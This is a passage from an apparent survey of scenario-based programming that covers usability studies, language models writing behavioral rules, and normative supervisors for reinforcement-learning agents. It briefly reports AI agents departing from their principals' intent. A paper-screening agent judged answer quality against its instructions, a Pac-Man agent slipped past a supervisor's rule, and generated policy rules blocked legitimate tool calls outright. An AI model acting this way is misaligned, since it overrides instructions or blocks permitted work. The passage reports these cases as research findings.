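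Clicking also can't express everything in a chart. Users need menus and dialogs to mark messages and conditions as mandatory or provisional, and menus to add loops and if-then choices. Prohibitions are especially awkward. To forbid a quick restart of the air conditioner, a user would have to demonstrate the restart, add the time limit and mark the whole sequence as one that must never happen.

Somebody also has to build the mock-up, which usually takes a programmer. Harel, Kugler and Weiss (2005), in *Some Methodological Observations*, report on four industrial projects: a drone's flight control computer, a reconnaissance camera system for fighter jets, the telephone service Depannage and a machine that prints and programs smart cards. They advise designers to think ahead about which scenarios they will want, because users can demonstrate only what the mock-up contains.

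A mock-up suited the smart-card machine well because its belt and stations are easy to draw. Most of the camera system and of Depannage had no natural picture, so for these parts the teams mainly used diagrams in which each object is a box listing its attributes and methods. Clicking on such a box is still play-in, but it requires some understanding of how the software is organized. Many learned agents would present the same problem. A mock-up of the Turtlebot needs little more than a room and three buttons, but an agent that answers customers' emails has no similar physical setting or controls to draw.

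### Writing in restricted English

Michal Gordon and David Harel developed another aid that lets users type requirements in restricted English. One of their examples is "when the user clicks the start, the display shows 'Hello World'". The tool parses the sentence with a fixed grammar, matches its nouns to objects in the system and draws the chart. It uses the wording to determine which events may happen and which must, so the user doesn't have to mark them. If a sentence has several possible meanings, the tool prompts the user to choose one.

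The tool also underlines problems, as a word processor underlines spelling mistakes. According to the Weizmann Institute's *How to Play In*, a green line can mean that information is missing, and the tool sometimes fills the gap with a default. This saves effort, but a user who doesn't know the notation may not realize that there was a choice to make.

In *Evaluating a Natural Language Interface for Behavioral Programming*, Gordon and Harel had 12 programmers try four ways of creating charts: English input, drawing by hand, play-in, and "show and tell", in which the user types a sentence but can click on an object instead of typing its name. All of them already knew the charts, nine from a graduate course and three from research, but none had used the English input.

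For the "Hello World" chart, drawing took an average of 7.6 minutes, play-in 5.3, English 5.25, and show and tell 4. Drawing was significantly slower than the two methods that use English, but the differences among the other three were too small to be reliable. When the programmers could choose a method for a longer task, nine of the 12 chose English. Several disliked switching between the keyboard and the mouse, which may explain why show and tell was less popular despite its speed. Two who preferred other methods found it hard to know how to phrase the sentences.

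The longer task was to program a game that teaches letters and colors. The game displays a random letter and a random color, and the player clicks the matching buttons, winning at five points. The seven participants who programmed it both ways averaged 25.7 minutes with charts and 29.6 in Java. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 participants rated the charts as easier than Java for this task, although two of the 12 had no experience with Java.

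The times measure how long participants took to feel finished, not to write a correct program. Gordon and Harel didn't ask participants to run their programs, so they couldn't count errors.

The report does show one likely error. The requirements didn't specify whether the player should click the letter or the color first. Participants using the English input didn't think about this, and their charts accepted only one order, so a child who clicked the right color and then the right letter would get no credit. The charts were over-specified because they required the two clicks in the order the participants happened to write them down. The order also mattered in all but one of the Java programs, but three of the Java programmers raised the question. Java forced them to write out the checks for both clicks, which gave them a reason to think about the order, and making rules easier to write can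 remove such reasons.

### Do programming habits help?

Non-programmers might have an advantage, because scenarios work differently from ordinary programs. For *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming*, Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2012) interviewed nine graduate students who had built systems with charts, alone or in pairs. Five of the seven projects contained charts that imitated the subroutines of ordinary programs.

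Charts run side by side, so one can start before another has finished. One student expected them to run in sequence, like function calls in an ordinary program. The student had a chart trigger a second chart with the event incRPM and then a third with the event Log, but the third could start while the second was still running. Some students noticed this problem and made each chart wait for a signal that the previous one had finished. That worked, but it turned independent scenarios back into a step-by-step program.

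The most experienced programmers also had trouble with rules about groups of objects. The notation lets people choose whether a chart applies to "one of these" or "all of these", and set a condition such as "is waiting". In one student's model of a road crossing, for example, a chart applies to any one of the waiting pedestrians, because only one of them has to press the button. Three of the six students with a computer science degree never used a condition to select only some of the objects, and some couldn't explain the difference between "one" and "all". The three students with less programming experience used both features sensibly.

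Three people are far too few to establish that inexperience helps, and all three had written programs before. A tool that seems easy can also lead people to take less care. One of the experienced students called the charts "programming for people who do not want to know programming" and modeled a pet cat carelessly. The student reasoned that if the cat didn't run away when a delivery arrived, perhaps it hadn't heard.

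*Spaghetti for the Main Course?* (Gordon, Marron and Meerbaum-Salant, 2012) looks for signs that people naturally write scenarios. It found that recurring patterns in the programs of students who had learned Scratch, a language of colored blocks for beginners, resemble the constructs of scenario-based programming. This is suggestive, but Scratch itself encourages separate scripts that each start on an event, so the patterns may come from the language rather than from how beginners think.

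Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues report interviews with programmers in *Scenario-Based Programming, Usability-Oriented Perception*. The programmers tended to take the viewpoint of someone using the system when they worked with charts, but thought more about its internal workings when they used object-by-object languages. The user's viewpoint is probably the right one for people who want to express what an agent should do.

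### Reading one scenario and predicting several

Being able to read scenarios is important even for people who never write them. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, for example, a developer inspects each scenario that a language model writes before adding it to the program.

In *Scenario-Based Programming*, Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2014) studied nine graduate students and 19 high-school students aged 17 and 18. The high-school students were majoring in computer science and had taken two introductory courses in Java. Working in groups, they used charts to build systems such as an elevator and a memory game. One of them explained a teammate's part of the project without difficulty and thought she had needed to ask about it perhaps once. The researchers interviewed only four of the 19, so this shows that some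 beginners can read each other's charts but not how many can.

Predicting what several scenarios do together is harder. A smart home from Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues, in *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, shows why. When somebody is in the room, the light and then the air conditioner should go on. When the room is empty, the light and then the air conditioner should go off. In an emergency, the lights should stay on. The last two requirements become these b-threads, slightly simplified:

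```
room_off:
    repeat forever:
        wait for RoomEmpty
        request LightsOff, or stop if RoomOccupied comes first
        request AirConditionerOff, or stop if RoomOccupied comes first

emergency_lights:
    repeat forever:
        wait for Emergency
        wait for EndEmergency, and meanwhile block LightsOff
```

Here "stop" means going back to the start of the loop. Each b-thread is easy to match to its requirement. But if an alarm goes off while people are in the room and everyone then leaves, room_off requests LightsOff, which emergency_lights blocks. While it is blocked, room_off can't go on to request that the air conditioner be turned off. The air conditioner keeps running in the empty room until the emergency ends, which could be dangerous if the emergency is a fire and the fan spreads smoke. The rule about emergency lights doesn't mention the air conditioner. The problem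 comes from the words "and then", which most readers would overlook.

The graduate students in the 2014 study mostly didn't try to predict such effects. They wrote a new chart without considering the existing ones, ran the whole system, and then corrected whatever they didn't like. With statecharts, the object-by-object notation they used for comparison, they had to plan how a new feature would fit in before writing it. One student remembered spending hours at the blackboard planning statecharts, but said the work "just flowed" with charts.

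Alexandron and colleagues interpret this as a reduced mental load. That is reasonable, but some of the load may have moved to debugging, which they acknowledge may be harder for people who build a system without a detailed picture of how it works. The comparison is also flawed because, as the student with the blackboard pointed out, the statechart project came first and so was harder anyway.

Ashrov and colleagues directly measured how well 109 engineering undergraduates could read code and predict its behavior. The students answered questions about a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off passengers on a grid. The b-threads added features such as refueling, or prevented mistakes such as dropping a passenger at the wrong place. In one task, students saw a requirement and some code, predicted what the code would do and judged whether it met the requirement. In another, they saw only the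 code and had to identify the requirement.

The experiment compared ordinary b-threads with a variant called context-oriented behavioral programming. In this variant, the programmer defines conditions such as "the room is empty" separately and attaches b-threads to them. A b-thread starts when its condition becomes true and ends when the condition becomes false. The b-thread for an empty room needs only two requests, because it no longer has to detect people coming back. But the reader has to look elsewhere to learn what "empty" means and which events change it.

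The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Students | B-threads | Predicting behavior | Judging whether code meets requirement | Identifying requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information systems | ordinary | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Information systems | with contexts | 65% | 58% | 60% |
| Software engineering | ordinary | 83% | 77% | 90% |
| Software engineering | with contexts | 81% | 68% | 74% |

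Students did better with ordinary b-threads than with contexts, and the differences were statistically significant in the last two columns but not for predicting behavior. Contexts seemed to help on three questions, two of which involved complicated override rules, but these differences could be due to chance. Students chose their sessions by time slot instead of being assigned at random, and the session on contexts was longer and more tiring. However, one of the researchers, Achiya Elyasaf, had introduced the context variant, so the result did not favor that researcher's own work.

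For non-programmers, the scores matter more than the comparison. These students had programmed for at least four semesters. They had attended a lecture on behavioral programming, done homework with a tool based on it and heard another lecture just before the test, and they could consult the slides during it. The ordinary programs they made predictions about contained at most three b-threads of a few lines each. Even so, the information systems students got about a quarter of the predictions wrong. A student who guessed whether the code met its requirement would presumably be right about half the time, so 71% is less impressive than it looks and 58% is rather poor.

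Errors also compound across requirements. If a reader identifies each requirement correctly 81% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of ten requirements right is about 12%. At 90%, it is about 35%. The experiment doesn't support the idea that people can check a set of b-threads just by reading it. The students might have done even worse with ordinary code, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

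### If-then rules in the home

Many people without training already write trigger-action rules ("if this happens, do that") for lights, heating and online services. These rules resemble simple scenarios, although most can't block an event that another rule requests. Ordinary users have taken part in studies of these rules, but not in studies of scenarios.

Ur, McManus and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home*, asked people what they would want a smart home to do and found that trigger-action rules could express most of the answers. In a usability test with 226 participants, people without programming experience quickly learned to create rules with several triggers or actions. This is the best evidence that ordinary people can write simple rules, but it doesn't show that they know what their rules will do in every situation.

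In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) distinguish triggers that happen at a moment, such as somebody coming home, from triggers that last, such as somebody being home. They also distinguish actions that are over at once, such as sending a message, from actions with a lasting effect, such as turning on a light. They found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing rules for a given behavior.

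The rule "if somebody is home, turn on the air conditioner" doesn't specify whether the air conditioner should go off when that person leaves, or come back on if the person switches it off by hand. A b-thread has to settle both questions, because it responds to and requests particular events. An author who hasn't thought about them will settle them by accident, as the programmers did when they fixed the order of the clicks.

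In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues tested how well people can predict what rules will do. They identified ten kinds of bugs, which involve timing, the flow of control and mistaken expectations, and showed prewritten rules to 153 people online. Half of the rules contained a bug. For most kinds of bugs, participants found it harder to predict what the rules would do when a bug was present, which is when a correct prediction would reveal a mistake.

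Expertise reduces such problems but doesn't eliminate them. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how learners and researchers understand linear temporal logic. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into formulas. One misconception was that p U q doesn't require q ever to happen, which turns a liveness requirement into a pure safety property.

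Charts and b-threads avoid the symbols of temporal logic, but the people who write them still have to decide whether something must eventually happen. B-threads may even make it easier to get that decision wrong, because a plain request looks like an obligation, as it did for the freight trains at the railway crossing.

### Changing a set months later

None of these studies followed non-programmers who maintained a set of scenarios over months. Ashrov and colleagues recommend ordinary b-threads for systems that have to be easy to maintain, but their participants only answered questions about code and never changed any. The researchers note that they didn't study fixing bugs or reorganizing existing code. The students in the two Alexandron studies built projects for a course, and the interviews were about how they built them.

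In the smart home, the b-threads that are easier to read may be harder to change. Suppose the owner buys a new motion sensor that reports an empty room under a different name. With ordinary b-threads, the owner must find and replace the old name both in the b-thread that turns things off and in the one that turns them on, which has to notice if everybody leaves before it has finished. With contexts, the owner changes only the definition of "empty". The version with contexts did worse in the reading test but has an advantage here, so that test can't settle which version people would maintain better.

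The industrial projects provide some experience with changes, though only from researchers, not lay users. Adding an object to a mock-up left the existing scenarios intact, but after deleting an object, the team had to demonstrate the affected scenarios again. Repeating demonstrations is a small nuisance with five scenarios, but with a hundred it requires remembering what each one was for.

Harel and colleagues recommend starting with small charts because they are easier to understand, but analyzing many of them together is slow because their events can interleave in so many ways. For the smart-card machine, the team merged many small scenarios into one large chart, which sped up the analysis by several orders of magnitude. They kept both versions and switched between them. Unless a tool does the merging, anyone who changes a rule then has to change it twice, and a mistake in either copy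 means the analysis no longer applies to the scenarios people read.

General rules are also harder to change than specific ones. The team generalized a scenario for one of the machine's card-programming stations to cover any station. The general version still works when somebody adds a station, but whoever edits it has to consider every station it covers. Harel and colleagues therefore suggest testing a few specific copies before writing the general rule. A shop manager who tells an agent "never offer a refund without a receipt" writes a general rule from the start, with perhaps one or two customers in mind.

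Users can also leave the old scenarios alone and add one that forbids whatever went wrong. Alexandron and colleagues (2014) mention this as a way to fix bugs without understanding how the system works inside. It would suit non-programmers, since they need only recognize a bad run and mark it as forbidden. But such a fix records what went wrong and not why, as the automatic patches for tic-tac-toe showed. The smart-home owner can't fix the running air conditioner this way, because the problem is an event that doesn't happen. Somebody has to edit the old b-thread to separate two requests that its original author put in sequence.

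The research on scenarios is limited in what it can establish by who took part. Even the high-school students had chosen to study computer science. Harel, one of the charts' two inventors, is an author of every study of charts described here and taught the graduate students' course. He also invented statecharts, so he had a stake in both sides of the comparison between the two, but students may still be reluctant to criticize their teacher's newer idea in an interview about their coursework.

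Non-programmers may be most useful for judging behavior rather than rules. Harel and Marelly point out that people who test a system in play-out can notice a wrong response without knowing anything about the charts. In the industrial projects, a working mock-up also made it easier to get comments from team members who weren't programmers. So a nurse or a shop manager could try out the behavior and object to what they see, while a programmer changes the scenarios. But people can object only to runs they try. To discover the problem with the air conditioner, somebody would have to set off the alarm, leave the room and check whether the fan was still running.

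## Can language models write the scenarios for people?

A shop manager who notices a wrong response still needs somebody to change the scenarios, and a language model could do the programming. *On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person state each requirement in ordinary language and the model write a scenario for it. Testing tools and a model checker would then examine the new scenario, both alone and together with the others. The person would review the results and, if something is wrong, reword the request instead of editing the code, so that the English description still matches the program.

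A language model first needs a short explanation of requesting, waiting and blocking, which a developer can write once and reuse. With this explanation, ChatGPT wrote correct scenarios for a tank with a hot and a cold tap. The prompt for the hot tap described its scenario almost state by state. The prompt for the rule that hot and cold pours must alternate gave only the requirement and an instruction to use blocking.

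ChatGPT could also find some conflicts. In one test, a red light flashed on every tick of a clock except every third, and a green light on every tick except every fifth. Asked whether at least one light flashes on every tick, ChatGPT correctly answered that both stay off on every fifteenth tick. It was less reliable on a similar problem in an extended paper, *Enhancing Scenario-Based Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2026). One event happened every 3 seconds, and another at second 77 and every 75 seconds after that. ChatGPT needed several corrections to work out that the two never coincide. It also failed to list all the paths through a small grid that pass through a given cell, so the method leaves exhaustive checks to a model checker.

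### A Connect4 player made of scenarios

Ayelet Berzack and Guy Katz tried this approach on a larger program in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*. They built an agent for Connect4, in which two players drop discs into a vertical board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The language model wrote the scenarios during development, and the finished scenarios choose every move without it.

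Their method has three steps:

1. The developer divides the desired behavior into narrow scenarios, described in plain text, and asks the model whether any are missing.
2. The developer explains scenario-based programming to the model, with examples.
3. The model writes one scenario at a time. The developer reads the code and has the model correct it before adding it to the program.

Requests for several scenarios at once often produced bloated and inconsistent code.

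Berzack and Katz used GPT-4 and later Claude to write scenarios, first for the rules of the game and then for strategies. These included preferring the center column and preventing forks, in which a player threatens two lines and the opponent can block only one. After each batch, a model checker searched for games that the opponent, red, could still win. Berzack and Katz then showed such a game to the language model and asked how to improve the strategy. They could also turn a lost game into a test by adding a scenario blocking every move not in that game. If the agent's new strategy works, the program can no longer play that game to the end.

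Early on, the model used functions that didn't exist. Its scenario for the human player, who picks a column, calculated where the disc would land. Other scenarios already handled this, so this one only had to request every slot in the column. The model also failed to identify why the agent had lost to a diagonal fork, with three red discs in a row and an empty slot at each end. Once the developers explained the problem, the model wrote a scenario that prevents such forks.

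The model also suggested soft blocks when the developers described a winning move that one strategy had blocked because it could lead to a fork.

The agent won every game against three programs available online. It played ten games against one called "Pro Player". The other two, "Unbeatable AI" and a player by Keith Galli, are deterministic, as is the agent, so a rematch would repeat the first game. The agent therefore won at most 12 different games. It also moved first in all of them, and the first player in Connect4 can always win with perfect play.

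The model checker proved that the agent wins from six positions, whatever red does next. Berzack and Katz had to set both players' opening moves in advance because the full game has too many states to check. In one of the six positions, the agent had already set up a fork. The proofs don't cover play from an empty board, and Berzack and Katz acknowledge that the agent may still lose in cases its scenarios don't handle.

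The study shows that a model can write most of the code for a capable agent made of separate rules. It provides little evidence about people who don't program, because the developers were specialists who read the Python code of each scenario. They also didn't build the same agent without scenarios, so it is unclear how much the scenarios helped.

### How much people have to tell the model

The model had already learned the rules of Connect4, but it can't learn a particular company's rules unless somebody writes them down. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) measured how much the written input matters, using 500 requirements from four products of a software company.

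Each requirement came as both a user story, which is a one-sentence summary of what somebody wants and why, and a detailed description. In one user story, a content manager wants to share files for a limited time so that outsiders can't open them later. The matching description specified that the expiry date must be in the future and that the system must send a notification 24 hours before access ends. Another language model, DeepSeek, rated the generated scenarios from 1 to 5.

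| Model | Story and description | Description only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.63 | 4.35 | 3.33 |
| Claude 3 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 3.16 |
| Gemini | 4.17 | 4.07 | 3.37 |

Unsurprisingly, all three models did much worse when given only the user story, since no model could infer from it that the company wants 24 hours' notice.

DeepSeek's ratings agreed only moderately to fairly well with those of human experts. DeepSeek also gave GPT-4's scenarios an average of 3.55 in an earlier experiment with 200 of the 500 requirements, but 4.63 in the later one with all 500, using the same inputs and instructions. The two averages can't come from the same set of ratings, because the other 300 scenarios would then have had to average 5.35 on a scale that ends at 5. The absolute scores are therefore unreliable, but the drop for user stories is large and appears for every model.

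These scenarios also test a system rather than constrain an agent. Each describes a starting situation, an action and an expected result, much like an existential chart. A test might share a file until December 31 and check that the system stores the date. An agent could pass this test and still share another file with no expiry date. Rathnayake and colleagues told the models to write only the most important case in which everything goes right, so their study doesn't measure how well models write prohibitions.

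*From Stories to Bugs*, again for testing, generated b-threads automatically from the machine-readable contracts of four web services. These contracts list each service's operations and data formats. A simple set of generated stories found none of 11 kinds of fault, while a richer set from the same contracts found all 11. But the researchers used separate checks, not the contracts, to determine what counted as a fault.

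### From written policies to blocked actions

Other 2026 projects generate rules that do constrain agents. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant whose policy requires it to close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. A language model turns this policy into a rule that reads the position of each window. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule requires the assistant to close the first two.

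Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, examined errors in such translations by having a model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules that block tool calls. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have started work. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read information, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

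The compiler catches such mistakes with fixed checks that don't use a language model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules because they couldn't work as written. A much larger model still made two of the same kinds of mistakes. Six of its 91 rules depended on information that the relevant tool doesn't accept, and another could never be satisfied.

A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of agents at work. During development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent had completed its task. People can interpret the results without programming skill, but the test finds only rules that block too much in recorded situations.

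Another way to involve people who don't program is to translate the rules back into English. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model writes out each generated rule as a sentence and compares that sentence with the original text. This comparison and five fixed checks are used to flag suspicious rules for a person to review. A manager could do that review, but might never see an error if the model makes the same mistake when writing the rule and when translating it back.

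In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a precise specification of a policy, then a program with a formal proof that it meets the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy and contains no conflicting rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that software can't check the match directly because ordinary language is ambiguous, so a policy may have no single correct translation.

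### Does this solve maintenance?

Maintaining scenarios might seem easy if a model can write them in seconds. The smart-home owner with a new motion sensor could ask the model to replace the old event name everywhere. A manager could change a sentence in the shop's policy and have the model regenerate the rules.

Language models can write rules quickly. In *ActPlane* (2026), language-model agents translated 607 written policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes. Just two policies needed a second attempt, but this shows only that the rules were in the correct format. Two other agents checked the meaning of all the rules, and people reviewed a random sample of 100 policies. At one minute per line, a person would need more than 21 hours to read all the rules.

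Harel and colleagues found that a small change to a request could alter other scenarios unpredictably, so they recommend comparing the new code with the old and retesting more than the part that was supposed to change. Even repeated runs on the same policy may produce different rules, according to *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026). This could affect the car assistant, which generates its rules anew at the start of each conversation.

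The principle of never editing the code creates its own difficulties. In a program that moved a robot around a grid, Harel and colleagues found these mistakes, among others:

- A scenario checked the cells around the robot's previous location instead of its current one.
- A condition that should have applied to a few lines controlled the whole rest of a scenario.
- A scenario waited for the robot's move twice in each round instead of once.

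The requests were already clear, so making them less ambiguous wouldn't help. The researchers suggest adding notes about past bugs to the request. Over time, though, a short statement of what somebody wants could fill up with warnings about programming errors that mean nothing to that person.

Tests that a model writes can miss the same things as its code. Harel and colleagues asked a model for a program that flashes a green light for half a second every three seconds, and then for a test. The test checked that the light was on for half a second and off for two and a half. If each on and off period lasted a thousandth of a second too long, the program could pass, but after about 38 minutes the light would flash halfway between the correct times.

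Someone therefore has to notice rules that sound right but are wrong, which is hard even for experts. The 2024 paper by Harel and colleagues includes a program that should flash a green light and a red light alternately, three times each. One of its scenarios, which the researchers wrote in English for ChatGPT, waits for a red flash and then blocks red while waiting for another red flash, when it should wait for a green one. Taken literally, the scenario blocks red forever after the first red flash, so the program stops after two or three of its six flashes. This may be only a misprint, but it is easy to miss because the sentence has the same form as the correct one for green.

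ChatGPT readily recognized that three rules for a self-driving car could conflict: stop at red lights, obey police officers and never injure anyone. People still have to resolve such conflicts, for example by deciding what the car should do when an officer waves it through a red light. The choice was easy in Connect4, because winning the game obviously matters more than avoiding a fork. It is harder for the shop, where the warehouse wants the replacement ordered before the cancellation and the finance department wants the opposite. A model can suggest a compromise, but the shop has to choose who bears the risk.

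### Are small scenarios easier to check?

Supporters of the approach reply that people have to review generated code anyway, and that many small scenarios are easier to inspect than one large program. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Boosting LLM-Based Software Generation by Aligning Code with Requirements*, give the best direct evidence. They asked GPT-4 to program the railway crossing from its first four requirements. Its ordinary Python program violated all four, and it was unclear which part of the code belonged to which requirement. When they asked for one b-thread per requirement, they found only one mistake, in the b-thread that should keep trains out until the barriers are down:

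```
repeat forever:
    wait for Approaching
    wait for Leaving, and meanwhile block Entering
```

Under this rule, a train can't enter until it has left. Replacing Leaving with Lower, the event that lowers the barriers, fixes it.

The first requirement is that trains approach, enter and leave in that order. Its b-thread waits for the three events in turn but never requests or blocks anything, so deleting it would change nothing. Yaacov and colleagues counted this requirement as met, which is defensible if it only describes how the sensor behaves, but the b-thread wouldn't prevent a wrong order. No other b-thread requests an approaching train either, so the program can't start by itself, and a check for trains entering while the barriers are up would find nothing wrong.

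They also had GPT-3.5 write programs in both styles for 20 small systems with 149 requirements in total, and ran each program 100 times. The b-threads followed 52 requirements better, ordinary Python followed 37 better, and the other 60 were tied. The paper calls this advantage statistically significant, but if the styles were equally good, b-threads would still lead by at least this much about 7% of the time. Newer models would probably do better in both styles, and the gap could grow or disappear.

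This experiment measured how well the programs behaved, not how easily people found their mistakes. The best evidence that small rules are easier to inspect comes from automatic checks. Yu and colleagues needed to examine only one rule at a time, along with descriptions of the tools and of the terms the rules use, to detect every kind of structural defect they had seen. For human reviewers, the evidence is mostly the experience of specialists such as Berzack and Katz, who found it helpful to focus on one scenario at a time. But they found the diagonal fork, and the winning move the agent missed, by running all the scenarios together.

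## What do people intend that their scenarios leave out?

An agent can obey every scenario and still behave in ways the people who wrote them didn't want. Corsi and colleagues noticed the Turtlebots' pointless turning only when they looked more closely at robots that were already good at reaching their targets. They then wrote one scenario for each unwanted behavior they had seen. They could easily have forbidden these behaviors in advance, but apparently nobody expected a robot rewarded for progress to turn back and forth on the spot.

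### Cases nobody foresaw

People who write scenarios may not need to foresee everything if they can add a scenario for each fault they find. Harel and Marron, in *Toward Scenario-Based Algorithmics*, consider this one of the main strengths of the approach. People explain a procedure one rule at a time and often remember something later, and a remark that starts "and I have forgotten to say that" can become a new scenario.

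*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, takes this approach with the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers took an agent that had learned to play for points and added the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Their program, a normative supervisor, removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses its next move. If Pac-Man breaks a rule anyway, the supervisor saves a report of the situation.

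In a milder version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The reports identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. The researchers added a rule against entering them when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. A drop from one ghost to none is too small to show that the new rule worked. A longer study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), gave the agent more training, and it ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games with or without the extra rule. The rule had probably corrected a weakness of one poorly trained agent.

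Two other additions in the 2022 study did real damage. The table gives results over 1,000 games.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts, and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and stay out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

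Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but the rule against eating them could still leave the agent stuck. The agent had learned to play without this rule, and when the supervisor removed its preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still. It could stay there until a ghost caught it. The last rule made winning impossible because the forbidden areas also contained food pellets. Both added rules reduced violations to zero, so a test that counted only violations would rank them above the original rule.

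Adding a rule after each fault also means the fault has to happen at least once. This is acceptable for pointless turns, but not for a fault that injures someone the first time it happens. A simulator can reveal such faults safely if its builders included the situations that cause them.

### Events that miss what matters

Something has to detect the events that scenarios refer to. Harel and Marron do this with sensor scenarios, which read a device and report the result as an event. In their main example, a program that sorts a list, the sensor compares two neighboring numbers and is always right.

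Robots' sensors are less reliable. The Turtlebot's rule against turning when the path is clear depends on seven distance readings. If a thin chair leg stood between two of the beams, the readings could show a clear path to a target straight ahead. The rule would then block both turns, and the robot could only drive forward into the chair.

Pac-Man's supervisor had a similar gap. The game has no "eat" action, only five moves, so the researchers had to define which moves count as eating a ghost. Moving north, for example, counts if a ghost that is already edible is close enough to the square to the north. But sometimes Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's square at the same time. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost wasn't edible yet, so the move was legal. The pellet then took effect and Pac-Man ate the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts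 unethically because it cannot recognize that the act is unethical.

Language models can detect events that are hard to define in code, but they also make mistakes. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes an agent that screens papers submitted to a research journal. It works in small steps and checks the web page before and after each one. For instance, after clicking the login button, it checks that the button has gone. The agent was told to check that authors had answered three questions and not to judge the quality of the answers, but it sometimes rejected them as inadequate. It also read only the first page of each paper, so it misjudged resubmissions that began with a list of changes.

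Michelson and colleagues argue that using more, smaller checks makes an error less likely to go unnoticed or do harm. That seems right for logging in, because the next step would fail if the login had failed. But no later step depends on whether the three answers exist, so a person has to review that decision.

Better detectors don't help if no event represents the harm. No scenario built from the Turtlebot's moves and sensor readings can forbid the robot from frightening a toddler or dragging a cable off a table. Engineers could add an event for each harm, but only if they thought of it first. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) assume that another technique, such as object detection, supplies the facts their rules refer to, and they acknowledge that this would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems.

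### "Do not, unless"

People often don't mention the exceptions to a prohibition until a case comes up. Harel and Marron imagine a manager who asks a developer to add a check wherever a program performs a certain action. The developer objects that this would be wrong in module P. The manager agrees and also exempts module P2, which has the same issue. As Harel and Marron point out, the exchange describes the new behavior precisely but leaves out why the check is wrong in P and P2. If someone later adds another module with the same issue, the rules won't exempt it.

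Exceptions are awkward to add to a behavioral program because an ordinary block is absolute. If a shop has a b-thread that blocks refunds without a receipt and the manager later decides to allow them for faulty goods, somebody has to edit that b-thread or make its block soft.

Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions directly. Deontic logic deals with obligations and permissions, and a defeasible rule is one that normally holds but can give way to another. The shop's policy could look like this:

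```
rule 1:  no receipt      =>  must not refund
rule 2:  faulty goods    ~>  refund
rule 3:  recalled goods  =>  must refund     (stronger than rule 1)
```

Rule 2 is a defeater, which can cancel a conclusion but can't establish one. It lifts the ban for faulty goods without requiring the shop to give a refund. Rule 3 requires a refund, and it overrides rule 1 because the manager ranked it higher. In general, an obligation holds if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. The manager can add rules 2 and 3 without changing rule 1.

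People also have intentions about what should happen after somebody breaks a rule. Logicians call these duties contrary-to-duty obligations. In an example by James Forrester, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a more practical example. A driver should keep ten meters from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind gets too close, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

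Such duties matter most when an agent can't comply with every rule. Where a behavioral program would deadlock, the supervisor scores each possible move by subtracting the number of rules it would break from the number it would follow, then lets the agent choose among the highest-scoring moves. Neufeld and colleagues took this idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting religious commands. But the score weights all rules equally, so breaking one serious rule scores better than breaking two trivial ones.

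The researchers tried a contrary-to-duty rule in one situation from their reports, in which Pac-Man couldn't avoid the risk of eating a ghost. Under the new rule, if Pac-Man ate a ghost, it had to be standing still. Moving east or west now broke two rules instead of one, so the supervisor recommended only standing still.

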